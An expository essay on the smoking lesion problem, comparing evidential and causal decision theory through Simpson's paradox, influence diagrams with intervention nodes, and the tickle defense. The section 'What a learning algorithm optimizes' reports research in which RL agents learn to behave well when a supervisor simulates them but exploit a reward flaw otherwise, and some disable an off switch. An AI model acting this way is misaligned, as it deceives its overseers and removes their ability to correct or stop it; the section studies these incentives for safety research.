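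Much of the dispute between the two theories turns on what "independent" means here. In the log, the lesion is not statistically independent of smoking, since 50% of smokers have it and 5.9% of non-smokers do. Under Jeffrey's proviso the principle therefore does not apply, and an evidentialist can refrain without violating it. Pearl considers this proviso excessive, because it also excludes every medical study in which some kinds of patients are more likely than others to seek treatment. Following Gibbard and Harper, he requires only that the act not change the probability of the state. For two acts f and g and an event B, the condition is:

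P(B | do(f)) = P(B | do(g))

The probability of the lesion is 20% whether someone makes the woman smoke or makes her refrain, so the condition holds and the principle favors smoking. Each act's expected payoff is a weighted average over the two groups, and the condition makes the weights the same for both acts. Smoking is better by 10 in each group, so its average is higher by 0.2 · 10 + 0.8 · 10 = 10.

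The mathematician Colin Blyth devised a game in 1972 that is a useful test of the proviso. In a version adapted to this log, a player chooses whether to draw people at random until she gets a smoker or until she gets a non-smoker, and she receives that person's payoff. Smokers have higher payoffs than non-smokers both among people with the lesion and among people without it. Yet she should choose a non-smoker, because the average payoff is −7.65 for non-smokers and −17.5 for smokers. CDT agrees with EDT here because her choice changes the chance of drawing someone with the lesion. An EDT agent who has only the log's frequencies values smoking and not smoking as if she were playing Blyth's game.

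Pearl regards the game as a counterexample to Savage's original wording, and reports that Savage denied this. A philosophical essay also titled *Simpson's Paradox* calls the alleged counterexamples spurious and the paradox harmless for rational choice, though risky for drawing inferences from data. These verdicts differ little in practice, because Pearl also keeps the principle with the causal proviso added.

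An evidentialist who rejects the principle is in an awkward position, because she would smoke whether a test showed that she had the lesion or that she didn't, but she refrains as long as she has no result. Novick called it "ridiculous" for a doctor's advice about a treatment to change in the same way once the doctor learns the patient's gender.

Newcomb's problem produces the same pattern, because an EDT agent who sees what is in the opaque box will take both boxes whatever it contains. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds that under EDT she should pay the predictor £100,000 not to reveal the contents. If she learns them, she will take both boxes, which is strong evidence that the opaque box is empty. Many one-boxers may accept that result, since they still expect to leave with most of a million pounds. Refusing to smoke brings the evidentialist no comparable reward, which may be why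 the lesion is the harder case for her.

### When the theories agree

The reversal depends on the numbers. Each variation below changes one feature of the original log:

| | E[R \| smoke] | E[R \| refrain] | E[R \| do(smoke)] | E[R \| do(refrain)] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original log | −17.5 | −7.65 | −4 | −14 |
| Smoking is worth 25 | −2.5 | −7.65 | +11 | −14 |
| Half of each group smokes | −4 | −14 | −4 | −14 |
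| Smoking adds 5 points to cancer risk | −22.5 | −7.65 | −9 | −14 |

Let p be the pleasure of smoking. The causal advantage of smoking is p. Its advantage in the log is p minus 19.85, because smokers have a cancer rate 19.85 percentage points higher and cancer lowers utility by 100. The theories therefore disagree whenever p is between 0 and about 19.85.

This threshold is the product of two quantities:

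45 · (0.50 − 0.059) ≈ 19.85

The 45 is the average loss from having the lesion, and the bracket is the difference between the shares of smokers and non-smokers who have it. The bracket can't exceed one, so if smoking were worth more than 45, no pattern of smoking habits could reverse the ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states that, in general, a reversal is impossible if one action's worst group does better than the other action's best group. Here, smokers with the lesion would average p − 50, which exceeds the −5 average of non-smokers without it when p is above 45.

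Philosophers tend to choose payoffs for which EDT and CDT clearly disagree. Di Lavore and Román (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories*, set smoking at +1 and cancer at −1,000. With these payoffs, EDT recommends not smoking whenever the cancer rate is more than a tenth of a percentage point higher among smokers than among non-smokers, so even a very weak correlation makes the theories disagree.

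If half of each group smokes, the smokers include 100 people with the lesion and 400 without. Of these, 50 of the 100 and 20 of the 400 get cancer, or 14% of all smokers, and non-smokers have the same rate. The lesion is as dangerous as before, but smoking is no longer evidence of it. Both gaps are zero, and the log averages equal the causal values. A large randomized trial would produce roughly this balance.

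When smoking is worth 25, the theories agree that it is better than refraining, but its average in the log is still 13.5 too low. This error can change the learner's choice once there is a third option. Suppose the log included another 100 people who chewed a gum worth 15, and 20 of them had the lesion, the same share as in the original population. Fourteen of the 100 would get cancer, so the gum would have a value of 1 under both theories. A learner that goes by the log averages would choose the gum, because smoking averages −2.5. The actual value of smoking is 11, so the learner would lose 10 points by choosing a product that is just as safe but less enjoyable.

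In the last variation, smoking also causes some cancer. Sjölander allows for this in his version of the problem, although many formulations exclude it. If smoking adds five percentage points to the risk in each group, 55% of smokers with the lesion and 10% of smokers without it get cancer. In the log, 104 of the 320 smokers get cancer, or 32.5%. This is 24.85 points higher than the rate among non-smokers, and smoking causes five of those points. If everyone smoked, the rate would be 0.2 · 55% + 0.8 · 10% = 19%, against 14% if nobody did. Smoking is now better by only 5, and the log makes it look worse by 14.85.

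The overall cancer rate in this log is 15.6%, which matches neither of the two rates that an intervention would produce. In the original log, the overall rate equaled the adjusted rate only because smoking had no effect on cancer. If smoking added more than ten points to the risk, its harm would outweigh its pleasure, and refraining would be the better choice under both theories. The learner would then choose correctly but still undervalue smoking by 13.5.

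An average effect of five points can also hide large differences between people. Suppose that, among the 1,000 people, smoking causes cancer in 50 who would otherwise have escaped it and prevents it in no one. Those 50 lose 90 points each by smoking, and everyone else gains 10. Sjölander proposes a "personal decision theory" in which each agent maximizes her own expected utility instead of the population's average. If all 1,000 people knew how smoking would affect them, the 50 would refrain, the others would smoke, and the average payoff would be −4.5, compared with −9 if everyone followed CDT. But they could not learn from the log which group they belonged to, because each row records only what happened after the action taken, not what would have happened after the other.

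## Influence diagrams with intervention nodes

In the smoking log, 27.5% of smokers get cancer, but the rate would be 14% if everyone smoked. A learner makes a mistake if it uses the smokers' rate to decide whether to smoke. The mistake is easy to make because the symbol A stands for both a recorded action and an action an agent is about to choose. Influence diagrams represent the two kinds of action differently.

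### Chance, decision and utility nodes

An influence diagram is a directed graph of a decision problem. Ronald Howard and James Matheson described them in 1981 for decision analysis. *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (Heckerman and Shachter, 1994) adapts them to represent cause and effect.

A chance node, usually an oval, stands for something the agent is uncertain about and does not choose, such as whether she has the lesion. It has a table of probabilities for each combination of values of its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. A decision node, usually a square, stands for something the agent chooses, and it has no probability table. A utility node, usually a diamond, gives the payoff for each combination of its parents' values.

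The meaning of an arrow depends on the type of node it enters. An arrow into a chance node allows that variable's probabilities to depend on the parent, and leaving the arrow out represents an assumption of conditional independence. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent will know the parent's value when she chooses. If smoking is a decision node, an arrow from the lesion to smoking means that she has seen her test result, not that the lesion makes her want to smoke.

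### The lesion problem drawn twice

Let G be the lesion, A smoking, C cancer and R the payoff. One way to draw the problem is to show how the log came about. In this log diagram, G, A and C are all chance nodes. Arrows run from G to A and C because the lesion makes people more likely to smoke and to get cancer. Arrows also run from A and C to R. Sjölander draws almost the same diagram, with an extra arrow from smoking to cancer. The probability tables use the frequencies in the log, where 20% of people have the lesion, the smoking rate is 80% with it and 20% without it, and the cancer rate is 50% with it and 5% without it.

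The other way is to show the choice a woman faces. In this choice diagram, smoking is a decision node, and it has no arrow from G because she does not know whether she has the lesion. All the other nodes, arrows and tables stay the same. G and A are connected only through the payoff, so whichever action she considers, the probability of the lesion is 20% and the probability of cancer is 14%. Smoking is worth −4 and refraining is worth −14.

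The learner errs when it fills the choice diagram with probabilities it estimated under the log diagram. Suppose its log has no lesion column. The learner draws smoking as a decision node with an arrow to cancer, then needs a probability of cancer for each choice. It uses the rates in the log, 27.5% for smokers and 7.65% for non-smokers, and chooses not to smoke. But those rates come from people whose smoking was influenced by the lesion, which also causes cancer. In the choice diagram, the lesion doesn't influence smoking, so the rates don't apply.

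A learner can make the same error even if its diagram includes the lesion, because the arrows in an ordinary probability model need not run from cause to effect. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) first draws Newcomb's problem with an arrow from the decision to the earlier prediction, and notes that this arrow is not causal. One could likewise describe the smoking log with an arrow from smoking to the lesion, giving the lesion a probability of 50% for smokers and 5.9% for non-smokers. This model reproduces every count in the log. But turning smoking into a decision node without changing anything else would make the model imply that a woman can make the lesion less likely by not smoking.

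In *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (Dawid, 2014), the statistician Philip Dawid explains the problem by imagining that he has a headache and is deciding whether to take aspirin. Taking it is a decision for him, but in a record of other people's headaches it is a random variable, because he had no say in who took it. If people take aspirin mainly for their worst headaches, he can regard himself as similar to the whole group, but he can't be similar both to those who took aspirin and to those who didn't, since they differ from each other.

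The same is true of a woman whose probability of having the lesion is 20%. She resembles the 1,000 people in the smoking log as a whole, but not the smokers or the non-smokers alone.

### Adding the intervention node

An intervention node, F, which Dawid calls a regime indicator, combines the log diagram and the choice diagram into one. In *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020), Dawid credits Pearl with pioneering such variables in 1993 and remarks that Pearl seems to have largely abandoned them soon afterwards. Dawid adopted them in a 2002 paper on influence diagrams. *Identifying Dynamic Sequential Plans* (2012) describes Dawid's version as a graph of ordinary variables in which the regime indicators are decision nodes. Heckerman and Shachter use a similar device, a "set decision", whose options are to set a variable to one of its values or to do nothing.

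For the lesion problem, F has three settings. Under the idle setting, people smoke or refrain as they otherwise would, and this is how the log arose. Under the other two settings, something outside the model makes everyone smoke or makes everyone refrain. F has a single arrow, which goes to A. Smoking is a chance node again and keeps its arrow from the lesion, so its probability depends on both G and F:

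| P(A = smoke \| G, F) | F = idle | F = smoke | F = refrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lesion | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Without the lesion | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |

The tables for the lesion, cancer and payoff are the same under every setting. The probability of a combination of lesion status g, action a and cancer status c is therefore

P(g, a, c | F) = P(g) · P(a | g, F) · P(c | g)

To find the cancer rate among smokers under the idle setting, divide the probability of smoking and getting cancer by the probability of smoking:

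P(cancer | A=smoke, F=idle) = (0.2 · 0.8 · 0.5 + 0.8 · 0.2 · 0.05) / (0.2 · 0.8 + 0.8 · 0.2) = 0.088 / 0.32 = 27.5%

When F is set to smoke, everyone smokes, so the denominator is one:

P(cancer | F=smoke) = 0.2 · 1 · 0.5 + 0.8 · 1 · 0.05 = 14%

This is the probability of cancer given do(A=smoke). Once the model contains F, do(a) is ordinary conditioning on F=a. Without F, computing the effect of do(a) required removing the behavior policy from the formula. With F, that step is unnecessary because the entries in the table for A don't depend on the lesion when F=smoke or F=refrain.

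"Conditioning" is a slightly loose word for this, because F is not random. Dawid compares F to a statistical parameter, whose value determines which of several probability distributions applies. Statements about independence from F still follow the usual rules, provided that no conclusion is about the distribution of F. F can also be treated as random, with any positive probabilities for its settings. As long as F is independent of G, the probability of F=smoke cancels out and the answer is still 14%.

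### When a log can stand in for an intervention

Two independences hold in the diagram with F. Writing ⊥ for "is independent of" and a vertical bar for "given", they are:

G ⊥ F

R ⊥ F | A, G

The lesion is independent of the setting of F because 20% of people have it whether F is idle, smoke or refrain. The payoff is independent of the setting given smoking and the lesion because it doesn't matter how a person came to smoke. For example, smokers with the lesion average −40 whether they chose to smoke or somebody forced them to.

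A learner whose log omits the lesion needs a stronger condition:

R ⊥ F | A

Dawid formally defines "no confounding" as the condition that the payoffs following an action have the same distribution whether the action arose in the usual way or through an intervention. If this condition holds, the average payoff after each action in the log is also the action's interventional value, and the learner can treat the log as experimental data. The condition fails in the lesion problem because smokers average −17.5 under the idle setting and −4 when F is set to smoke.

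The diagram shows that this failure is possible without any arithmetic. In a procedure Dawid describes for reading independences from a graph, one keeps only the variables in question and their ancestors, joins any two nodes that share a child, and drops the arrowheads. Two variables are independent given the conditioning variables if every path between them then passes through at least one of those variables. Both F and G have arrows to A, so the procedure joins them and creates a path from F to G to C to R. This path does not pass through A, so conditioning on A alone does not guarantee that F and R are independent. Conditioning on G as well blocks the path.

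F and G are independent at first, but they become linked once we know that a person smokes. If she smokes and F is idle, the probability that she has the lesion is 50%. If we learn instead that a government forced her to smoke, the probability returns to 20%, because the order fully explains her smoking. Among smokers, the setting of F therefore gives information about the lesion and, through the lesion, about the payoff.

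If the log did have a lesion column, the independences that hold would be enough. Dawid calls a recorded variable that satisfies them a sufficient covariate. He also explains why we can't tell from a log without one whether it is confounded. Let A* be what a person would do if left alone. Under the idle setting, A equals A*. Under the other settings, A equals F, but A* is still a fact about the person. The log can stand in for an intervention only if people with different values of A* fare equally well when they take the same action.

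In the lesion problem, if everyone had to smoke, 27.5% of those who would have smoked anyway would get cancer, compared with 7.65% of those who would have refrained. But nobody in the log smoked after intending to refrain, so the log lacks the data for this comparison. Dawid concludes that the case for "no confounding" has to rest on something other than the data, most convincingly on knowing that a randomizing device assigned the actions.

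The DIG trial nearly made the missing comparison for digoxin. Earlier use of the drug roughly indicates what a patient's own doctor would have prescribed, and even among patients given a placebo, earlier users died more often than the others.

The diagram keeps its arrow from the lesion to smoking even when F is set to smoke, so a reader has to learn from the probability table that the lesion then has no influence on the action. *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* (2023) reformulates Dawid's diagrams so that they also capture independences that hold only under an intervention.

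### Two diagrams for the same log

The calculation with F relied on knowing that the lesion causes both smoking and cancer. Suppose a learner has only the smoking and cancer columns, which contain 88 smokers with cancer, 232 smokers without it, 52 non-smokers with cancer and 628 non-smokers without it. The common-cause diagram reproduces these counts. So does a diagram with no lesion at all and an arrow from smoking to cancer, if 32% of people smoke, smoking gives them a 27.5% risk of cancer, and everyone else has a 7.65% risk. Adding F to both diagrams gives the following:

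| | Common cause | Direct effect of smoking |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer among smokers, F = idle | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| Cancer among non-smokers, F = idle | 7.65% | 7.65% |
| Cancer if F = smoke | 14% | 27.5% |
| Cancer if F = refrain | 14% | 7.65% |
| Value of smoking | −4 | −17.5 |
| Value of refraining | −14 | −7.65 |
| Best action | Smoke | Refrain |

The two diagrams fit the log equally well but lead to opposite recommendations. They differ only in what they imply when F is not idle, and F is idle in every row, so a longer log of the same kind would not distinguish them. The learner has to assume the arrows rather than learn them from this log. An experiment that randomly assigned people to smoke or not would show which diagram was right.

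Heckerman and Shachter give a similar pair of diagrams, one in which smoking causes lung cancer and one in which a person's genotype causes lung cancer while smoking affects only her pleasure. They regard cause and effect as subjective, so two people can hold these different views and both be "correct", provided each acts consistently with her beliefs. This is a reasonable standard for rational choice, but acting on the wrong diagram leads to large losses. With the payoffs above, someone who smokes because she wrongly believes in a common cause loses 9.85 on average, and someone who refrains because she wrongly believes that smoking is harmful loses 10.

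Correct probabilities for every possible decision may not show what the decision affects. Heckerman and Shachter's example is a bet on a fair coin. The chance of winning is one half whether the player calls heads or tails, so an ordinary influence diagram needs no arrow from the call to the result. But on any given toss, calling heads instead of tails changes whether she wins. They therefore introduce the fixed set, which contains the variables that would take the same value whatever the decision-maker chose. In a causal influence diagram, as they define it, no decision can change a variable once its parents have their values.

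Dawid assumes less, because the arrows in his diagrams have no causal meaning beyond the independences one can read from the graph. For example, the arrow from the lesion to smoking might be there because a gene causes both the lesion and a taste for tobacco, while the lesion itself has no influence on smoking. As long as this gene affects cancer only through the lesion, G ⊥ F and R ⊥ F | A, G still hold, and smoking is still worth −4. A learner therefore doesn't need to know the full causal structure to value an action, as long as it has good reasons to accept the independences that involve F.

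### Whether the agent's own setting is evidence

An evidentialist can question whether F is independent of G. The diagram has no arrow from G to F, but the lesion may have affected the brain a woman uses to decide how to set F. If people with the lesion are more likely to set F to smoke, then choosing that setting is evidence of having the lesion. Suppose people with the lesion would set F to smoke 80% of the time, people without it would do so 20% of the time, and both would otherwise set F to refrain. The probability of cancer given F=smoke would then be 27.5%, and adding F would only have moved the original problem to another node.

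A weaker correlation might not change her decision. If the lesion raised the probability of choosing to smoke from 40% to 60%, the probability of cancer would be 17.3% given F=smoke and 11.4% given F=refrain. Smoking would be worth about −7.3 and refraining about −11.4, so EDT would recommend smoking, as CDT does. With these payoffs, EDT recommends refraining only if the lesion is at least 22 percentage points more probable given F=smoke than given F=refrain.

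One causalist reply is that F has no probabilities. Dawid takes this position about his own choice of whether to take aspirin, which he treats as a free decision outside the probability model. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the decision is correlated with a hidden state. But a psychologist who knew the woman well could assign probabilities to her decision, and she might find those estimates convincing. Leaving the probabilities out of the model is a convention and does not show that her choice carries no information about the hidden state.

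The causalist has a better reply based on what an intervention is. If the lesion influences the woman's deliberation, that deliberation is one of the usual causes of smoking, and it belongs under the idle setting. The other settings of F represent something different, namely fixing the action by means that have nothing to do with the lesion. The independence of F and G is then part of the definition of an intervention and makes no prediction about who will choose to smoke. Heckerman and Shachter's fixed set supports the same reply. The woman has the lesion or lacks it whatever she decides, and this remains true even if people with the lesion usually decide to smoke. (It would stop being true if gene therapy that could remove the lesion were among her options.)

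This supports 14% as the answer to what smoking would cause. It doesn't show that a person should base her choice on that answer, and an evidentialist can ask why she should care about an outside intervention that isn't going to happen. Evidential and causal decision theorists can therefore accept the same diagram and still disagree about whether she should evaluate her own act as A=smoke with F idle or as F=smoke. The disagreement has no practical effect if nothing links the choice to the hidden state, which an engineer may be able to check when the agent is a machine.

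### What a learning algorithm optimizes

We can know how a machine chooses without knowing which decision problem its training has led it to solve. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies reinforcement learning agents whose chosen actions do not always take effect, for example because a supervisor overrides a dangerous action or a damaged motor fails to carry one out. The paper uses influence diagrams to represent the structure that each learning algorithm optimizes, which may differ from the causal structure of the process that generates the algorithm's data.

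Their results depend on what each algorithm does with an override:

- **Q-learning** updates its estimate for the action that took effect, and assumes that it will be able to take the best available action at the next step. Langlois and Everitt prove that its estimates converge to the correct values for an environment without overrides, provided that every action keeps occurring in every state. The agent therefore learns to act as if the supervisor did not exist.
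- **Virtual Sarsa** replaces the best next action with one drawn from the agent's own policy. If this policy gradually comes to favor the actions with the highest estimates, the algorithm converges to the same values as Q-learning.
- **Empirical Sarsa** uses the next action that actually took effect. It takes future overrides into account but ignores the possibility that the supervisor will override its current action. The equations it tries to solve sometimes have no solution, but if they have one, the algorithm converges to it.
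- **Evolution strategies** try out whole policies and favor those that collect more reward. Since they compare only policies and total rewards, the policy they aim for is the best one in the environment with its overrides.

An algorithm that accounts for overrides has an incentive to avoid them. Langlois and Everitt distinguish two such incentives, one to steer toward situations with less supervision and another to adjust the policy so that the supervisor has no reason to step in. In their diagrams, evolution strategies have both incentives, Empirical Sarsa has only the first, and Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa have neither.

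They tested the algorithms in a small environment where an agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one. In either task, it can do the work as intended or exploit a flaw in the reward. Doing the work pays 0 in the simulated task and 2 in the real one, and exploiting the flaw pays one point more. When the agent enters the real task, a supervisor first simulates how its policy would behave in the simulated task. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor stops the agent, which costs it 3 points. To ensure exploration, the environment sends the agent to the task it did not choose 10% of the time. In each of 100 training runs, every algorithm arrived at the policy shown here, and the average payoffs follow from the rules:

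| | Task chosen | In the simulated task | In the real task | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Does the work | Exploits | 2.7 |

Here, F represents the supervisor, which either leaves the agent's action alone or sets it to something else. Q-learning can still learn correct action values from these data because the payoff and the next state depend only on the current state and the action that took effect. Thus R ⊥ F | A, X, where X is the recorded state, and an action that the supervisor forced is as informative as one that the agent chose. The payoff is low instead because the algorithm treats choosing an action as if it guaranteed that the action would take effect.

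The condition would fail if the supervisor reacted to something missing from the recorded state. For example, if a human supervisor braked for hazards the car's sensors did not detect, the data would be confounded and Q-learning would undervalue braking.

Evolution strategies achieved the highest payoff in the table by finding a policy that behaves well when the supervisor simulates it and exploits the flaw when the task is real. Langlois and Everitt consider the results of Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable for the supervisor, despite their lower payoffs, because the supervisor keeps catching them and can see that something is wrong with the reward.

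But ignoring overrides can be unsafe. Langlois and Everitt also tested two environments from earlier work, one with an off switch and one with a bottle of whisky that makes the agent's later actions erratic. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the switch but avoided the whisky.

### Decision-rule nodes

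Like the predictor in Newcomb's problem, the supervisor that simulates the agent responds to the agent's policy and not only to what it does on one occasion. This is hard to represent in a diagram with a single node for the action. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) says that treating an agent's action as one indivisible node may be convenient in practice, but expresses doubt that this allows CDT to identify the best action.

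MacDermott and colleagues add a node for the agent's policy. In their mechanized causal graphs, each ordinary variable has an extra parent, its mechanism, which determines how the variable's probabilities depend on its other parents. An action's mechanism is the agent's policy. Unlike in an influence diagram, the action has a probability distribution, so one can either condition or intervene on it. Sjölander adds a related variable for the decision theory that an agent follows.

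In Newcomb's problem, the decision rule has an arrow to the action and another to the mechanism behind the prediction. That mechanism determines the prediction, and the prediction and the action together determine the payoff. MacDermott and colleagues use this graph to distinguish three theories:

- EDT conditions on the action. Taking one box is evidence about the decision rule, which is evidence about the prediction. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000.
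- CDT intervenes on the action. This cuts the arrow from the decision rule to the action, so the action is no longer evidence about the prediction, and CDT recommends both boxes.
- Functional decision theory (FDT) intervenes on the decision rule. A one-boxing rule leads both to taking one box and to a prediction of one-boxing, so FDT recommends one box.

EDT requires only a behavior log of similar agents in the same situation, while CDT requires an experiment that assigns actions at random, run by someone outside the system. If the predictor could foresee the assignments, it would fill the boxes accordingly, and the experiment would reproduce the evidential values. An experimenter could also assign decision rules at random before the predictor examines the agents, which would measure the effect of being the kind of agent that follows a given rule.

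No experiment of this kind is available for FDT in its full form. MacDermott and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a prisoner's dilemma between two agents that run identical source code. Physically changing how one copy runs would not change the other, whereas FDT asks what would happen if the code produced a different result wherever it ran. Such a change is easy to imagine, but MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how to learn its effects from observation or experiment.

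Choosing a rule can also lead to different actions than choosing an act when the agent sees evidence first. In a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, the predictor puts in the million if it predicts that the agent would take only that box after seeing the money. An agent that follows EDT or CDT and sees the million takes both boxes, because it already knows what they contain. The predictor foresees this and usually leaves the box empty, so such agents average $11,000. An agent whose rule is to take one box when the million is there, and both when it is not, averages $990,010. To choose this rule, the agent has to evaluate whole rules without first updating on what it sees.

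Decision-rule nodes also help distinguish Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the decision rule toward the prediction. If the lesion works by changing how people decide, its arrow runs from the lesion to the decision rule. Setting the rule from outside would therefore change the prediction but not the lesion. *Functional Decision Theory* makes the same distinction with binding commitments. A CDT agent would gladly commit to taking one box if she could do so before the prediction, but she would refuse to commit to not smoking, because that would not improve her chance of survival.

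Under a theory that conditions on the decision rule instead of intervening on it, the rule would still be evidence about the lesion. MacDermott and colleagues find that this theory seems to differ from FDT only in cases such as the smoking lesion, which philosophers doubt is well defined, partly because the standard description omits how the lesion leads to smoking. If it works through cravings, an agent may be able to notice them before she decides.

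## Conditioning on the agent's inclinations and circumstances

A woman who craves cigarettes knows that she craves them, but the smoking log does not record cravings. Many evidentialists hold that EDT recommends smoking once she takes the craving into account. In their view, the advice to refrain comes from applying the theory carelessly. Under EDT, an agent conditions on everything she knows, whereas the log averages condition only on the act.

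### The tickle defense

The philosopher Ellery Eells gave the best-known version of this reply, the tickle defense, in a 1982 book. As Khan (2023) explains in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, the name comes from a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the agent's little finger tickles exactly when the predictor has put the million in the box. The tickle already tells him about the money, so his choice gives him no further news. Hidden causes rarely announce themselves this clearly. Eells therefore relied on something he thought every deliberating agent has, which is knowledge of her own beliefs and desires. Applied to the smoking lesion, the argument has three premises:

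1. The lesion affects whether a woman smokes only by giving her an urge to smoke.
2. She knows whether she has the urge when she decides.
3. Among people with the urge, those with the lesion are no more likely to smoke than those without it, and the same is true among people who lack the urge.

Write T for whether she has the urge. The last premise is then P(A | T, G) = P(A | T). Independence is symmetric, so it follows that

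P(G | T, A) = P(G | T)

Given the urge, the probability that she has the lesion is the same whether or not she smokes. Since smoking does not itself cause cancer in this problem, the same is true of her probability of cancer.

We can check this by adding an urge column to the smoking log. Suppose 175 of the 200 people with the lesion have the urge, as do 100 of the 800 people without it. Of those with the urge, 90% smoke, and of those without it, 10% do. The original smoking rates still hold, because 175 · 0.9 + 25 · 0.1 and 100 · 0.9 + 700 · 0.1 both equal 160. The table multiplies every count by four to avoid fractions of a person:

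| | Smokers | Non-smokers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the urge | 333 of 990 got cancer (33.6%) | 37 of 110 (33.6%) | 370 of 1,100 (33.6%) |
| Without the urge | 19 of 290 (6.6%) | 171 of 2,610 (6.6%) | 190 of 2,900 (6.6%) |
| All | 352 of 1,280 (27.5%) | 208 of 2,720 (7.65%) | 560 of 4,000 (14%) |

A woman who notices the urge learns that she has a 63.6% chance of having the lesion. That is bad news, but nothing she does next makes it better or worse. Smoking is worth −23.6 to her and refraining −33.6. For a woman without the urge, the values are 3.4 and −6.6. EDT recommends smoking in both cases, by the same 10 points as CDT. (The figures assume that smoking is equally pleasant for everyone, which may be generous to people who have no urge to do it.)

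Richard Jeffrey proposed a similar repair to his own theory that does not mention common causes. In his ratificationism, an agent should choose the act that will look best to her once she has decided on it. If she has decided to refrain, her probability of cancer is 7.65%, so refraining is worth −7.65, but lighting a cigarette after all would be worth 2.35. If she has decided to smoke, smoking is worth −17.5 and backing out is worth −27.5. Smoking is therefore the only act that looks best once she has decided on it. This reasoning requires that her decision carry all the evidence about the lesion, so that a last-minute slip adds none.

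Khan reports that the philosopher Simon Huttegger found a gap in both accounts, since neither explains how the agent comes to know her beliefs and desires well enough. He fills it with a model of deliberation that he takes from Brian Skyrms. In that model, the agent's probability of choosing an act changes in proportion to the act's current advantage:

dP(smoke)/dt ∝ EU(smoke) − EU(refrain)

As an agent leans toward one act or another, she learns more about what she wants, and in Huttegger's version the correlation between her act and the hidden state fades. In Newcomb's problem, this leads an evidentialist to take both boxes, and Khan proves that she does so regardless of how the correlation fades.

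That proof does not extend to every decision problem. In Death in Damascus, Death tells a woman that he will come for her tomorrow, and he is good at predicting where she will be. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, which has a small downside. Plain EDT recommends staying, because she expects to die either way and staying avoids that downside. Under CDT, leaning toward either city makes the other look safer, and some causal theorists conclude that she should flee with a probability slightly below one half. Khan finds that Huttegger's evidentialist reaches no settled answer here, because the result depends on how the correlation fades. So the tickle defense makes EDT agree with CDT in the lesion problem but does not guarantee agreement in general.

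### When the agent cannot feel the cause

The tickle defense also needs the agent to know her urge very precisely. Suppose a woman judges correctly whether she has it 90% of the time, and her mistakes have nothing to do with the lesion or with what she goes on to do. Her smoking is then still some evidence about the urge, and through it about the lesion:

| | Cancer if she smokes | Cancer if she refrains | EDT recommends |
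|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks she has the urge | 32.8% | 14.0% | Refraining |
| Thinks she lacks the urge | 14.0% | 6.7% | Smoking |

It is strange to recommend that people who believe they crave cigarettes abstain and that the others smoke. Most people who think they have the urge but refrain are mistaken about having it, which is why they do so well. With these payoffs, a woman's judgment about her urge has to be right about 97.5% of the time for EDT to recommend smoking whether or not she thinks she has it. If a learner's urge column came from a questionnaire, the answers would have to be equally accurate.

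Many logs have no column for the agent's inclinations, and a hidden cause may have no effect that the agent can feel. *Functional Decision Theory* credits the smoking lesion problem to Skyrms (1980) and specifies that the agent can neither directly observe nor control whether she has the lesion. It does not stipulate that she can feel the lesion's effects.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, suspects that the tickle defense is "perhaps too clever". He asks whether people really favor smoking for this reason, or whether they reason causally and add the tickle afterwards to keep causation out of the account. He also repeats an argument from Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT, that an agent who can tell whether she has the tickle is not in a real smoking lesion problem, meaning one that could help decide between the theories. The urge column supports this, because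 the two theories agree in each of its rows. An evidentialist can welcome this if every realistic lesion influences the choice through something the agent feels.

Neal therefore considers a lesion that instead influences which decision theory people follow. In his story, everyone wants to smoke, and everyone knows that smoking is correlated with cancer but does not cause it. People with the lesion tend to follow CDT and smoke, while people without it tend to follow EDT and refrain. The urge column would then contain "yes" in every row, so conditioning on it would change nothing, and the log averages would still favor refraining.

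Both Eells and Ahmed rejected this kind of case. Ahmed argued that a realistic lesion would also cause smoking in people who had never heard of the correlation. Those people would act the same way under either theory, so the lesion can't be working through their choice of theory. Neal responds by stipulating that everybody has heard of the correlation. Eells argued that a common cause could change a rational person's beliefs and desires but not her decision rule. This assumes that rational people have all settled on the correct rule, and Neal cites decades of careful disagreement about Newcomb's problem as evidence that they have not.

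An evidentialist might apply the tickle defense again, this time to her knowledge that she follows EDT. From that knowledge she can already infer that she probably lacks the lesion, so she may as well smoke. But if evidentialists generally reasoned this way, they would smoke as often as everyone else, and the correlation in the story would disappear. Neal thinks one should smoke in his version too. He compares it to noticing that sensible people get cancer more often than foolish ones, which would hardly be a reason to act foolishly. Fewer people share that intuition than agree that one should smoke in the ordinary lesion case, and Neal allows that an evidentialist might accept the advice to abstain.

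### Total evidence and the reference class

A program is in a better position than a person to rule out hidden influences on its choice. Suppose a program has studied the smoking log and must now decide whether a person it knows nothing about will smoke. Its choice depends on its code and on the log, neither of which the person's lesion can affect. Write K for everything the program knows, including this fact about itself. EDT applied to all of its evidence maximizes

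E[R | A=a, K]

Given K, the program's choice gives no evidence about the lesion, so P(G | A=a, K) equals P(G | K), and the action values are the causal ones, −4 for smoking and −14 for refraining. A careful evidentialist program would therefore ignore the correlation between smoking and the lesion, because it arose among people whose lesions influenced their smoking.

This argument relies on the principle of total evidence, which requires basing one's probabilities on everything one knows. It challenges the premise that the agent's choice is the same kind of event as the choices in the log. If the argument succeeds, averaging the log amounts to EDT only for an agent that counts itself among the logged people. An ordinary learner stores only average payoffs, so it cannot record a fact like "no lesion influences my choice".

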